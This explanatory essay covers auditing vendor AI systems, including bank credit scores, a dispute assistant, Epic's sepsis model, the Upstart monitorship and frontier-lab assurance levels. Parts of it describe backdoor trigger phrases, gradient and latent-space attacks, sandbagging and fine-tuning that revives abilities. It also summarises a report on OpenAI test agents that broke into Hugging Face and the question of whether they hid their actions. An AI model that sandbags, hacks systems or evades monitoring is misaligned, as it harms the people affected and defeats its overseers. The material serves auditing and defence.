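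ORCAA's auditors begin by asking the people affected, "For whom could this system fail?" They aim for a finding that a layperson can understand. In O'Neil's hypothetical student loan example, average interest rates differed by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after accounting for borrowers' credit scores. The client would then keep measuring for as long as it used the system, as a pilot watches cockpit instruments.

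O'Neil's scheme depends on someone with access to the model looking for the cause after the auditor reports harm. A bank that builds its own model can assign an employee to do this, but it may have no way to make a vendor's engineers look. Voluntary audits have a related weakness. In AlgorithmWatch's interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said that the companies that make the worst algorithms would never hire her. A buyer can partly avoid this problem by hiring an auditor to study the buyer's own records, with or without the vendor's approval.

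### A gap in approval rates

In her slides for *Explainable Fairness* (2022), O'Neil sets out five steps. The auditor chooses an outcome, infers which group each person belongs to, and measures the outcome for each group. If the groups differ, the auditor asks whether legitimate factors explain some of the difference, then measures again with those factors taken into account. The bank can use its own records to do all this for the credit score it bought.

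Suppose the bank approves 62% of applicants in group A and 55% in group B, a gap of 7 percentage points. Some of the gap could be chance. With 5,000 applicants in each group, its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 5,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0098,

or 0.98 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.9 points. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller bank with the same approval rates and 200 applicants in each group.

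| | 5,000 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 3,100 (62%) | 124 (62%) |
| Approved, group B | 2,750 (55%) | 110 (55%) |
| Gap | 7 points, plus or minus 1.9 | 7 points, plus or minus 9.6 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 5.1 to 8.9 points | −2.6 to 16.6 points |
| Ratio of approval rates (B to A) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 1.05 |

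The larger bank can be confident that the gap is real, but the smaller one cannot tell which group fares worse. It would need about 775 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points. With 200, it could truthfully report no statistically significant difference even if group B faced a gap of 16 points.

The ratio, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio, measures the size of the difference relative to group A's approval rate. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The larger bank would pass, even though chance cannot plausibly explain its gap. The smaller bank cannot tell whether its ratio is above or below 0.80.

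The larger bank can now look for legitimate factors that explain the gap. Suppose 1,000 applicants in group A and 1,500 in group B have missed a payment in the past two years. Among applicants with clean records, the bank approves 70% of group A and 67% of group B. Among those who missed a payment, it approves 30% and 27%. These rates produce the same totals as before, but the gap between applicants with similar records is 3 points, plus or minus about 1.8. Missed payments account for the other 4 points.

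Someone still has to decide whether missed payments should count. O'Neil suggests a balancing test that divides a measure of how well a factor predicts the outcome by a measure of how closely it tracks race, but she doesn't specify a passing score.

### Audits of car insurance and online loans

ORCAA used this approach for the District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB). DISB had earlier examined some insurers' pricing models. It concluded that they worked as intended and contained no factor that would directly introduce bias, but it could not determine whether they were unintentionally biased. For *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* (2024), DISB collected quotes, premiums and losses from 23 insurers and did not require details of the models' structure, variables or weights.

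Black drivers paid an average of $1,031 a year and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. After the auditors accounted for age, driving record, coverage limits and several other factors, $271 of the gap remained. The department had not collected credit-based insurance scores or data on home-ownership discounts, so it could not say how much of the remainder they explained.

The same audit's findings depend heavily on which outcome is tested. Among policies with usable loss data, insurers paid out 60 cents per dollar of premium on Black drivers' policies and 36 cents on white drivers'. O'Neil's 2022 slides had proposed this loss ratio as the outcome to test in car insurance. Black drivers fare better than white drivers on that measure, although they fare worse on premiums. DISB concentrated on premiums because the price matters so much to consumers, and called for further study of why losses differ.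 More data would not settle which measure of fairness to use.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses profit as the outcome for testing loans. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to every group should earn similar returns, and an unusually high return from one group suggests that the lender overcharged it. The study covered 79,251 loans that a US online lending platform made in 2019. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their actual risk, women paid too much and Black borrowers too little. An auditor who compared only approval rates could have missed both errors.

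The platform withheld its risk score but supplied the score's input variables. Coots and colleagues built a substitute score from those variables, and it overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers'. They then checked the finding without the substitute and found that, at any given interest rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than white ones. A regulator could repeat that check with only interest rates, repayment records and estimates of who belongs to which group.

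They could not determine why the errors arose. Adding race and gender to the model could remove the errors statistically, but US lending law forbids that. They had the finding O'Neil wants from an audit, but the lender still had no obvious lawful way to fix the errors.

### Rare failures

A bank can measure an approval gap with a few thousand cases, but it needs far more to rule out a rare failure. Suppose it worries that the dispute assistant will occasionally show one customer another customer's transactions. It runs *n* random test conversations and sees no such failure.

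If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have had more than 30 cases.

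After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to 10 in a million, the bank would need 300,000 clean tests, and a person or a program would have to check every conversation for the failure.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose 2% of customers write through a translation app. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would include about 60 of theirs, and 60 tests without a failure would show only that the group's failure rate is at most 5%. In a million uses, the 1,000 failures that the overall bound allows could therefore all occur in this group's 20,000 conversations. If the bank's staff wrote the test messages themselves in fluent English, the sample would include no such customers, and the bound would not apply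 to them. Fraudsters are a harder problem, because they look for failures deliberately and no random sample of ordinary customers represents them.

O'Neil's preference for real records helps here, but a new product has no records yet. The bank could run the assistant on old complaints before launch, but those customers were writing to human staff, and the bank cannot know how they would have answered the assistant's questions.

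### The Epic sepsis model

A model for predicting sepsis shows what a buyer's records can reveal. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and one in three patients who die in hospital has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose health-record software is used by more than half of US hospitals, released a proprietary model to warn staff about sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which regularly gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

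Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A model that assigned scores at random would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. They compared its scores with whether patients met clinical criteria for sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

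| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Alerts are most useful for patients clinicians have overlooked, but the model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

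Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why the study's figures differed from Epic's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. In effect, it had trained the model to predict sepsis at the point when clinicians recognised it. Singh thought this definition was unhelpful to hospitals and patients, though he did not consider Epic's analysis wrong. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

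The model's measured accuracy depended heavily on when its scores were taken. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same health system. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they also excluded scores from after clinicians had begun tests or treatment. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order enters the patient's record and the model raises the score, so the alert reflects a suspicion the doctor already had.

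This result supports O'Neil, because the researchers exposed a basic flaw by changing which scores they counted. But a hospital that ran only the first test would have concluded that the model was excellent.

Epic replaced the model in 2022. It had begun work on the new version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022), so the study cannot have been the only reason for the change. According to corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it.

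In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, each of which had adapted it to local data. It outperformed the original at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. But at an alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold.

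In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local adaptation at three Boston-area hospitals. Counting each hospital stay once, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Counting each prediction separately, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, they found an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

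These tests came late. Hospitals had used the original model for about three years before the Michigan study appeared, and the four-system study of its replacement came more than three years after the replacement's release. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original. Any hospital that stored the scores and its patients' diagnoses had the evidence it needed for a test, so Epic's secrecy was not the main obstacle. The hospital also needed researchers with the time and skill to use that evidence.

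### What outcome testing needs

Testers need to know the outcome for everyone the model affects, but lenders learn about repayment only from people who received loans. Coots and colleagues point out that a lender could turn away some minority applicants at random, price loans fairly for the rest, and still pass their profit test.

The outcome also has to measure what matters. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted future costs as a proxy for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the proportion of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor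 who compared the scores only with later costs could have missed the problem.

To compare groups, testers need to know who belongs to each. US law generally bars lenders from collecting race data for loans other than mortgages, so auditors estimate race from surnames and addresses, and DISB's auditors also used first names. If the method is well calibrated, 90% of the people it gives a 90% chance of being Hispanic will describe themselves as Hispanic, but it will still mislabel many individuals. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such estimates can significantly understate racial disparities. For the dispute assistant, the bank probably has no record of customers' first languages and would have to guess them from their messages.

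Lenders also need a reason to test for discrimination. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) documents how they did so just before the current US administration began trying to dismantle the rules that shaped their practices.

Finally, testers need enough cases, and small buyers may have to combine theirs. If 100 banks each had 200 applicants per group, together they would have 20,000 per group, enough to reduce the margin of error on a 7-point gap to about 1 point. DISB could require every car insurer in its market to submit data, but a small bank can't require this of other banks, so they would have to agree to share their records. They would also have to use the same version of the score and record approvals and group membership in the same way. Even then, a combined result could hide a bank where the score works badly, as the sepsis model did at some hospitals.

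## Position two: auditors need access inside the vendor

The bank's own records can show which customers a model has already treated badly. They contain nothing about future failures and seldom show why a model fails. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors therefore need access to the model itself and to the records of how its developer built it. Their 2024 paper framed the later debate, including O'Neil's defence of black-box audits.

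"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that black-box tests are useful but that white-box and outside-the-box access allow far more scrutiny, so anyone who wants more scrutiny should ask for more access. It also argues that auditors should disclose what access they had, because readers cannot otherwise interpret the results. When the paper was written, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on black-box access and a few documents.

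### Five limits and five replies

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. O'Neil replied to each on her blog, mathbabe. She called all five wrong, but she accepts three as facts and denies only that they matter. Her replies are stronger for some products than for others.

A model can receive far more inputs than anyone can test, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues warn that such guesses miss unusual failures. One example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model, for instance through its training data. O'Neil replies that she does not guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get. That data works well for testing the credit score, which takes a fixed set of details about each applicant, because next year's applicants will mostly resemble last year's. But it is a poor test of the dispute assistant, which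 accepts any text. If a planted phrase made the assistant approve every refund, the bank's records would not contain that phrase until a fraudster used it.

Black-box testers also cannot study a system's components separately. O'Neil agrees, but says an auditor only has to establish whether something is going wrong. That is enough for the credit score, provided that the vendor then looks for the cause. For the assistant, the bank may need to know about the components even when nothing is going wrong. Suppose the language model sometimes reveals other customers' transactions, but the vendor's filter catches every case. The bank would find no problem in its tests and would not know that a small change to the filter could expose customers' transactions.

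The third limit is that test results can mislead. A system may pass simple tests for discrimination while reasoning in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw. O'Neil says an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on a battery of tests. Her argument is persuasive for the credit score if the tests use real loan decisions, since a vendor could pass them only by changing how the score treats real applicants. To test the assistant, the bank would rely more on invented conversations, and a model may behave differently in those than in real ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test of its abilities.

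Black-box audits are also weak at explaining decisions. Auditors usually change the inputs and see what happens to the output. Casper and colleagues cite research in which such methods failed to identify what had caused a decision, and other research in which people manipulated them to disguise harmful decisions. A language model's own account of how it reached an answer also tends to be wrong. O'Neil agrees that explanations are unreliable, calling explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense", and tells auditors to look for harm instead. Her reply is weaker for the credit score. A US lender that declines an applicant generally has to give its main reasons, and if the score is a simple formula, someone who can read it can check whether those reasons are true. She is closer to right about the language model, because methods for reading its internals are still imperfect.

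Finally, black-box tests are little help with repairs. A developer can retrain the model on the examples it got wrong, but this may not fix the cause of the errors. O'Neil leaves repairs to engineers, which is sensible for both products, but an auditor may still need to check whether the vendor's repair worked. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor can judge this better if she sees the old and new versions of the model and the data used to retrain it.

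The two sides seem to have different systems in mind. O'Neil mostly discusses systems that make one kind of decision about many people and leave a record of the results. Casper and colleagues worry more about general-purpose models that could fail in rare and serious ways. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system and a general-purpose assistant could reasonably accept O'Neil's argument for the first and Casper and colleagues' argument for the second. But it would take experiments to show how much more auditors find with deeper access.

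### What access to the model adds

An examiner with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently. Suppose she wants to know whether any message can make the dispute assistant recommend a refund regardless of the facts. With black-box access, she writes messages and reads the replies. White-box access also lets her run a program that uses the model's gradients to estimate which change of wording would most increase the probability of "refund". The program makes that change and repeats the process many times. The resulting message may look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

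Outsiders can partly imitate this method. Casper and colleagues report that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models of 2023, came from researchers who developed them on an openly available model and then tried them on the closed ones. A bank could hire a tester to do the same without the vendor's help. Fraudsters could do it too, so it is in the bank's interest for someone to search the actual model first.

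The examiner can also run a latent space attack, in which she alters the model's internal values directly instead of looking for a message that would alter them. The attack can reveal a weakness that nobody has yet found a way to trigger, and if the model withstands it, she has stronger assurance about its worst behaviour. But she may spend time on weaknesses that no real message could trigger.

Tests alone can miss rare failures, however many the examiner runs, but reading the internal values can provide evidence that a failure is absent. An examiner who understood how the assistant computes its recommendations could predict how it would respond to whole classes of messages. Researchers have thoroughly worked out such computations only for simple tasks, and Casper and colleagues call doing so for larger tasks an open challenge.

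Examiners use fine-tuning to look for dormant abilities. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model often keeps the underlying ability, and further training on a few examples can bring it back. An examiner can test for this by retraining a copy of the model on such examples. This matters to the bank because the assistant's vendor fine-tuned a general-purpose model on example disputes and may have unintentionally weakened its safeguards.

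### What auditors learn from records and staff

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. If the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one region, an auditor can test for biases they may have shared. With the developer's code and settings, she doesn't have to redo work that may have taken the developer months. Auditors can also find problems in the training data itself. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used datasets.

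An auditor can also learn from the vendor's files how responsibly the developer behaved. The credit score vendor's files might show that its staff knew the score was unstable for people with only one credit card and released it anyway. Casper and colleagues expect developers to take fewer risks if they know auditors will read such files.

Interviews can fill gaps in the files. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues designed a review that combines interviews with an examination of data, models and test results (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They call it assurance because they use "audit" to mean a review of outcomes only. The reviewers question everyone from the leaders responsible for a system to the people it affects, rate the system against a list of good practices, and recommend improvements.

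They tried the review on a tool that labels business documents at a large company and on one that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They found problems specific to each system, which is encouraging for a first trial. But they did not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes, so a vendor's staff could give good answers in interviews and still have built a poor credit-scoring model.

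### A proposal for auditing the largest developers

Good access does not guarantee a good audit. According to Casper and colleagues, Raji and colleagues identified five general limitations of algorithm audits in 2022: the audits' scope, the auditors' independence, level of access and professionalism, and the public disclosure of methods and results. Kim and colleagues also drew on a design by Raji for companies that audit themselves.

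Brundage and colleagues address all five limitations in their January 2026 proposal, and Casper is one of the authors. They set out eight principles for auditing the developers of the most capable models:

1. Auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
2. They examine the whole company, including systems that it uses only internally.
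3. They state how much confidence readers can have in their conclusions.
4. They get deep access, on terms that protect the company's secrets.
5. They keep monitoring after the first review and withdraw conclusions that no longer hold.
6. They are experts and independent of the company, which is difficult if the company pays them.
7. They follow a standard process but choose their own methods, and document the work so that others can check it.
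8. They report clearly, and publish a summary or redacted version if the full report is confidential.

Supporters of this position want auditors to examine whole companies because people can draw wrong conclusions about one system from an accurate finding about another. An auditor might correctly conclude that a company's public chatbot is safe, but a vendor might rent a version with different filters for its own assistant. A product can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may behave differently once a vendor connects it to software that can pay refunds.

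Brundage and colleagues call their four levels of assurance AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion the auditor could reach | What the auditor could still miss | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal probabilities and reasoning, a few internal documents | In three weeks of tests, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Feasible, with early pilots done |
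| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, extensive internal documents, some training data, interviews | We repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Not yet; early 2027 at best |
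| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Entirely new methods of evasion | Not yet; late 2027 at best |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for these developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Full white-box access begins only at AAL-3. So even if every developer followed the recommendation, its auditors would lack much of the access that Casper and colleagues describe.

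### What the bank could take from such an audit

Neither of the bank's vendors would normally get such an audit, though the assistant vendor could if it had significantly extended the language model's capabilities.

The bank could learn from an AAL-2 report on the model company that the auditor had repeated some of the company's safety tests with the same results, and that the auditor had examined the same model that customers use. The bank could not establish either fact on its own. It would still have to read the report's scope and exclusions carefully, since it would probably receive only the public version.

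The auditor would not have tested whether the dispute assistant rejects valid claims from customers who write imperfect English. Whether it does depends partly on the vendor's software and the bank's settings. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, so the bank would still have to validate the assistant.

### Giving access without leaking secrets

Auditors can work on the vendor's premises and leave without a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, which the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out with over 300 experts from about 80 countries. For the credit score, one examiner could read the formula at the vendor's office and report on it to all the client banks, so the banks would not need to see it themselves.

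A restricted interface can give auditors de facto white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In one version, the developer gives auditors a mock model and mock data to build their tests on, then runs the finished tests on the real ones. The developer has to consider carefully what the interface returns, because although a small subset of a model's weights is unlikely to pose much risk, certain combinations of weights and internal values could let someone reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate.

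Brundage and colleagues also want to keep the auditors' tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise prepare its model for them. They mention that OpenMined has tried software for this two-way secrecy with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in production.

Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks. Companies negotiating a merger already use "clean teams", whose members may see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An audit firm could similarly divide sensitive material among its staff. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level that developers already accept from their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

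If some material is too sensitive to share even on these terms, the developer could provide a summary, perhaps written by AI, but the auditor would be less likely to notice what it omits. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs an online lending platform and supplies banks with an AI model that uses information about applicants, including their education, to help decide whom to approve and at what interest rate. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that using education data could lead to discrimination, particularly against communities of colour. That December, they and Upstart agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under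 the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the firm would choose the tests after consulting the parties.

Relman Colfax brought in machine-learning consultants and a statistician. Three of its reports, all titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, give the team's methods (2021), main results (2022), and final assessment (2024). Upstart gave the monitors its data, its pricing software, and enough information about its model to train alternative versions.

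The monitors found no evidence that any single input acted as a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age, but they could not rule out that the model was combining harmless inputs into such a stand-in. The approval rate for Black applicants was also less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the monitors' threshold for looking further.

An outside tester could have found that gap from Upstart's decisions alone, but the monitors needed deeper access to find out whether a fairer model was possible. Under US law, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group may have to replace it if a less discriminatory model would serve the same legitimate purpose. Relman Colfax concentrated on two alternatives.

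| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 90% or more |
| Prediction error, on Upstart's measure | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, which the monitors knew was false. The monitors would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. However, Upstart updated its model before they finished, so they recommended that it apply their method to future versions.

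The parties never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. The monitors estimated that the existing model's performance might vary by about 10 points and accepted any alternative within that range. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly. These methods can give opposite answers. Suppose analysts test both models on the same loans, and a bad year raises both errors together. They might then know the 4.8-point difference to within 1 point without knowing either model's error to within 10. Upstart would call Model 2 measurably worse, while the monitors would call the difference too small to matter in practice.

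The monitors had some evidence for their view. In a test on later loans, two models that had differed by 8.9 points performed almost identically, though the monitors interpreted the test cautiously. In the final report, Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. But investors who fund the loans might well care about a 3.6% fall in expected profit, and the monitors accepted that a court could side with Upstart.

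Upstart adopted nearly all the monitors' other recommendations, including the 90% threshold. It called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The monitors' access let them identify a fairer model, but they could not make Upstart use it.

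A bank that lends through Upstart could apply only part of this work to its own loans. The monitors excluded applicants who did not meet any partner bank's minimum criteria, and in 2021 they used one bank's lending limits to represent the rest. Protecting Upstart's confidential information also made their tests significantly slower and more laborious than a company's internal tests or a regulator's confidential ones. The monitors left many specific results out of the public reports.

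### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices. Two worked at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They planned two days on site but spent six, over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under.

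METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI requested one of the questions and set the dates the investigation would cover. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's 37-page report, released the same day, covered a longer period. METR did not see that report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming it.

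The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. They began with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and OpenAI supplied a larger set of about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved.

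METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. METR stated on the report's first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR stood by those conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

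A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called these terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. This criticism is stronger about the investigation's scope than about its access to evidence, since OpenAI provided more data when METR asked. A bank that rents an OpenAI model would want to know whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but METR had agreed not to assess them.

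### Cost, secrecy and scarce auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A vendor with 2,000 client banks could recover $600,000 by charging each $300, but a vendor with 20 would have to charge each $30,000. An audit of a simple credit score should cost much less, though a small vendor would still have few clients to share the cost.

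Vendors can also save money by auditing some things less often. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare audits of models, of the systems around them and of company governance. They rate model audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, and governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting. A vendor could therefore pay for a model audit after each major change and a governance audit once a year.

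Upstart and OpenAI both gave outsiders deep access, so trade secrets need not prevent an audit. But both companies had agreed to the access, and Upstart's monitors suspected that many other companies would have refused it.

The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Many experts on the most capable models hold shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor. AI can also do some of the reading. Three METR researchers used AI agents to help review 1,300 very long transcripts, which they could not have read themselves in the six days they had, but the agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time. According to Gomez and colleagues, traditional IT and security auditors can do much of the work on the systems around a model, which leaves specialists free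 to examine the model itself. Credit score vendors should have less trouble finding auditors, since banks and consultancies already employ people who validate such scores.

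## Position three: buyers can rely on attestations and certificates

Few buyers can afford to send their own examiner to a vendor, and most vendors wouldn't admit one from every customer. Supporters of the third position want someone qualified to examine the vendor once and let every customer use the result. The bank could then spend its time on its own borrowers and settings, which nobody else can check for it.

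Suppose a credit score vendor has 1,000 client banks, and each bank's annual review takes 60 hours of the bank's time and 15 of the vendor's. Together they spend 75,000 hours a year, mostly on the same questions. A shared examination might take 3,000 hours, plus 10 for each bank to read the result, or 13,000 in all. A bank with two people in its risk department would also get a better review than it could do itself.

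*What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards to address the added risk they take on when they rely on vendors for AI. These banks already struggle with their core providers, the companies that run their main account-keeping systems. In September 2026, regulators said that core providers sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence, according to *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026). A bank that cannot get answers from its core provider will probably do no better with an AI vendor.

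If a single examiner misses a fault, every customer who relies on the examination misses it too. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 banks would have reviewed the score seriously, each with a 10% chance of finding a particular fault. If those chances were independent, at least one bank would find it 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20), whereas a single expert might have a 60% chance. This comparison overstates the advantage of separate reviews, because validators who all read the same vendor summary tend to miss the same things, and a bank that finds a fault may not tell the other 999.

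### What the documents cover

Vendors already offer several documents that customers can share. The table shows what each might add to the bank's file on its credit score.

| Document | Who stands behind it | Something the bank might learn | What the bank still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report, type 1 | An auditor the vendor pays | On 1 March the vendor had a rule that a second engineer must approve each change to the score | Whether the engineers followed the rule |
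| SOC 2 report, type 2 | An auditor the vendor pays | All the changes the auditor sampled that year had a second engineer's approval | Whether the score predicts default |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body the vendor pays | The vendor has a procedure for assessing harm to applicants | What the vendor found when it used the procedure |
| Model card | Usually the vendor alone | The vendor measured an AUC of 0.78 on loans made from 2019 to 2022 | Whether an outsider would get the same figure, or one close to it for this bank's applicants |
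| Component list | Usually the vendor alone | The score's software includes a package with a known security flaw | How any component affects an applicant's score |

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security. The vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", and which of its systems the auditor examines. Vendors often advertise "SOC 2 certification", but the auditor issues an opinion and may list exceptions, so a customer has to read the report.

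For a type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the vendor's controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Auditors test many controls by sampling. If engineers skipped the approval step for 5% of changes, a sample of 25 changes would include none of those changes about 28% of the time (0.95^25).

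A type 2 report is valuable to the bank, which has no other way to monitor who can alter the vendor's code, but it doesn't cover the accuracy of the vendor's scores. A vendor that scored applicants at random could get a clean report if it protected their data and properly approved its random-number code. Even when the report covers "processing integrity", the auditor checks that the system processes data completely and correctly for the vendor's stated purpose. For a credit score, this mainly means that the software applies the vendor's formula correctly, and the formula may still be wrong about which borrowers will repay.

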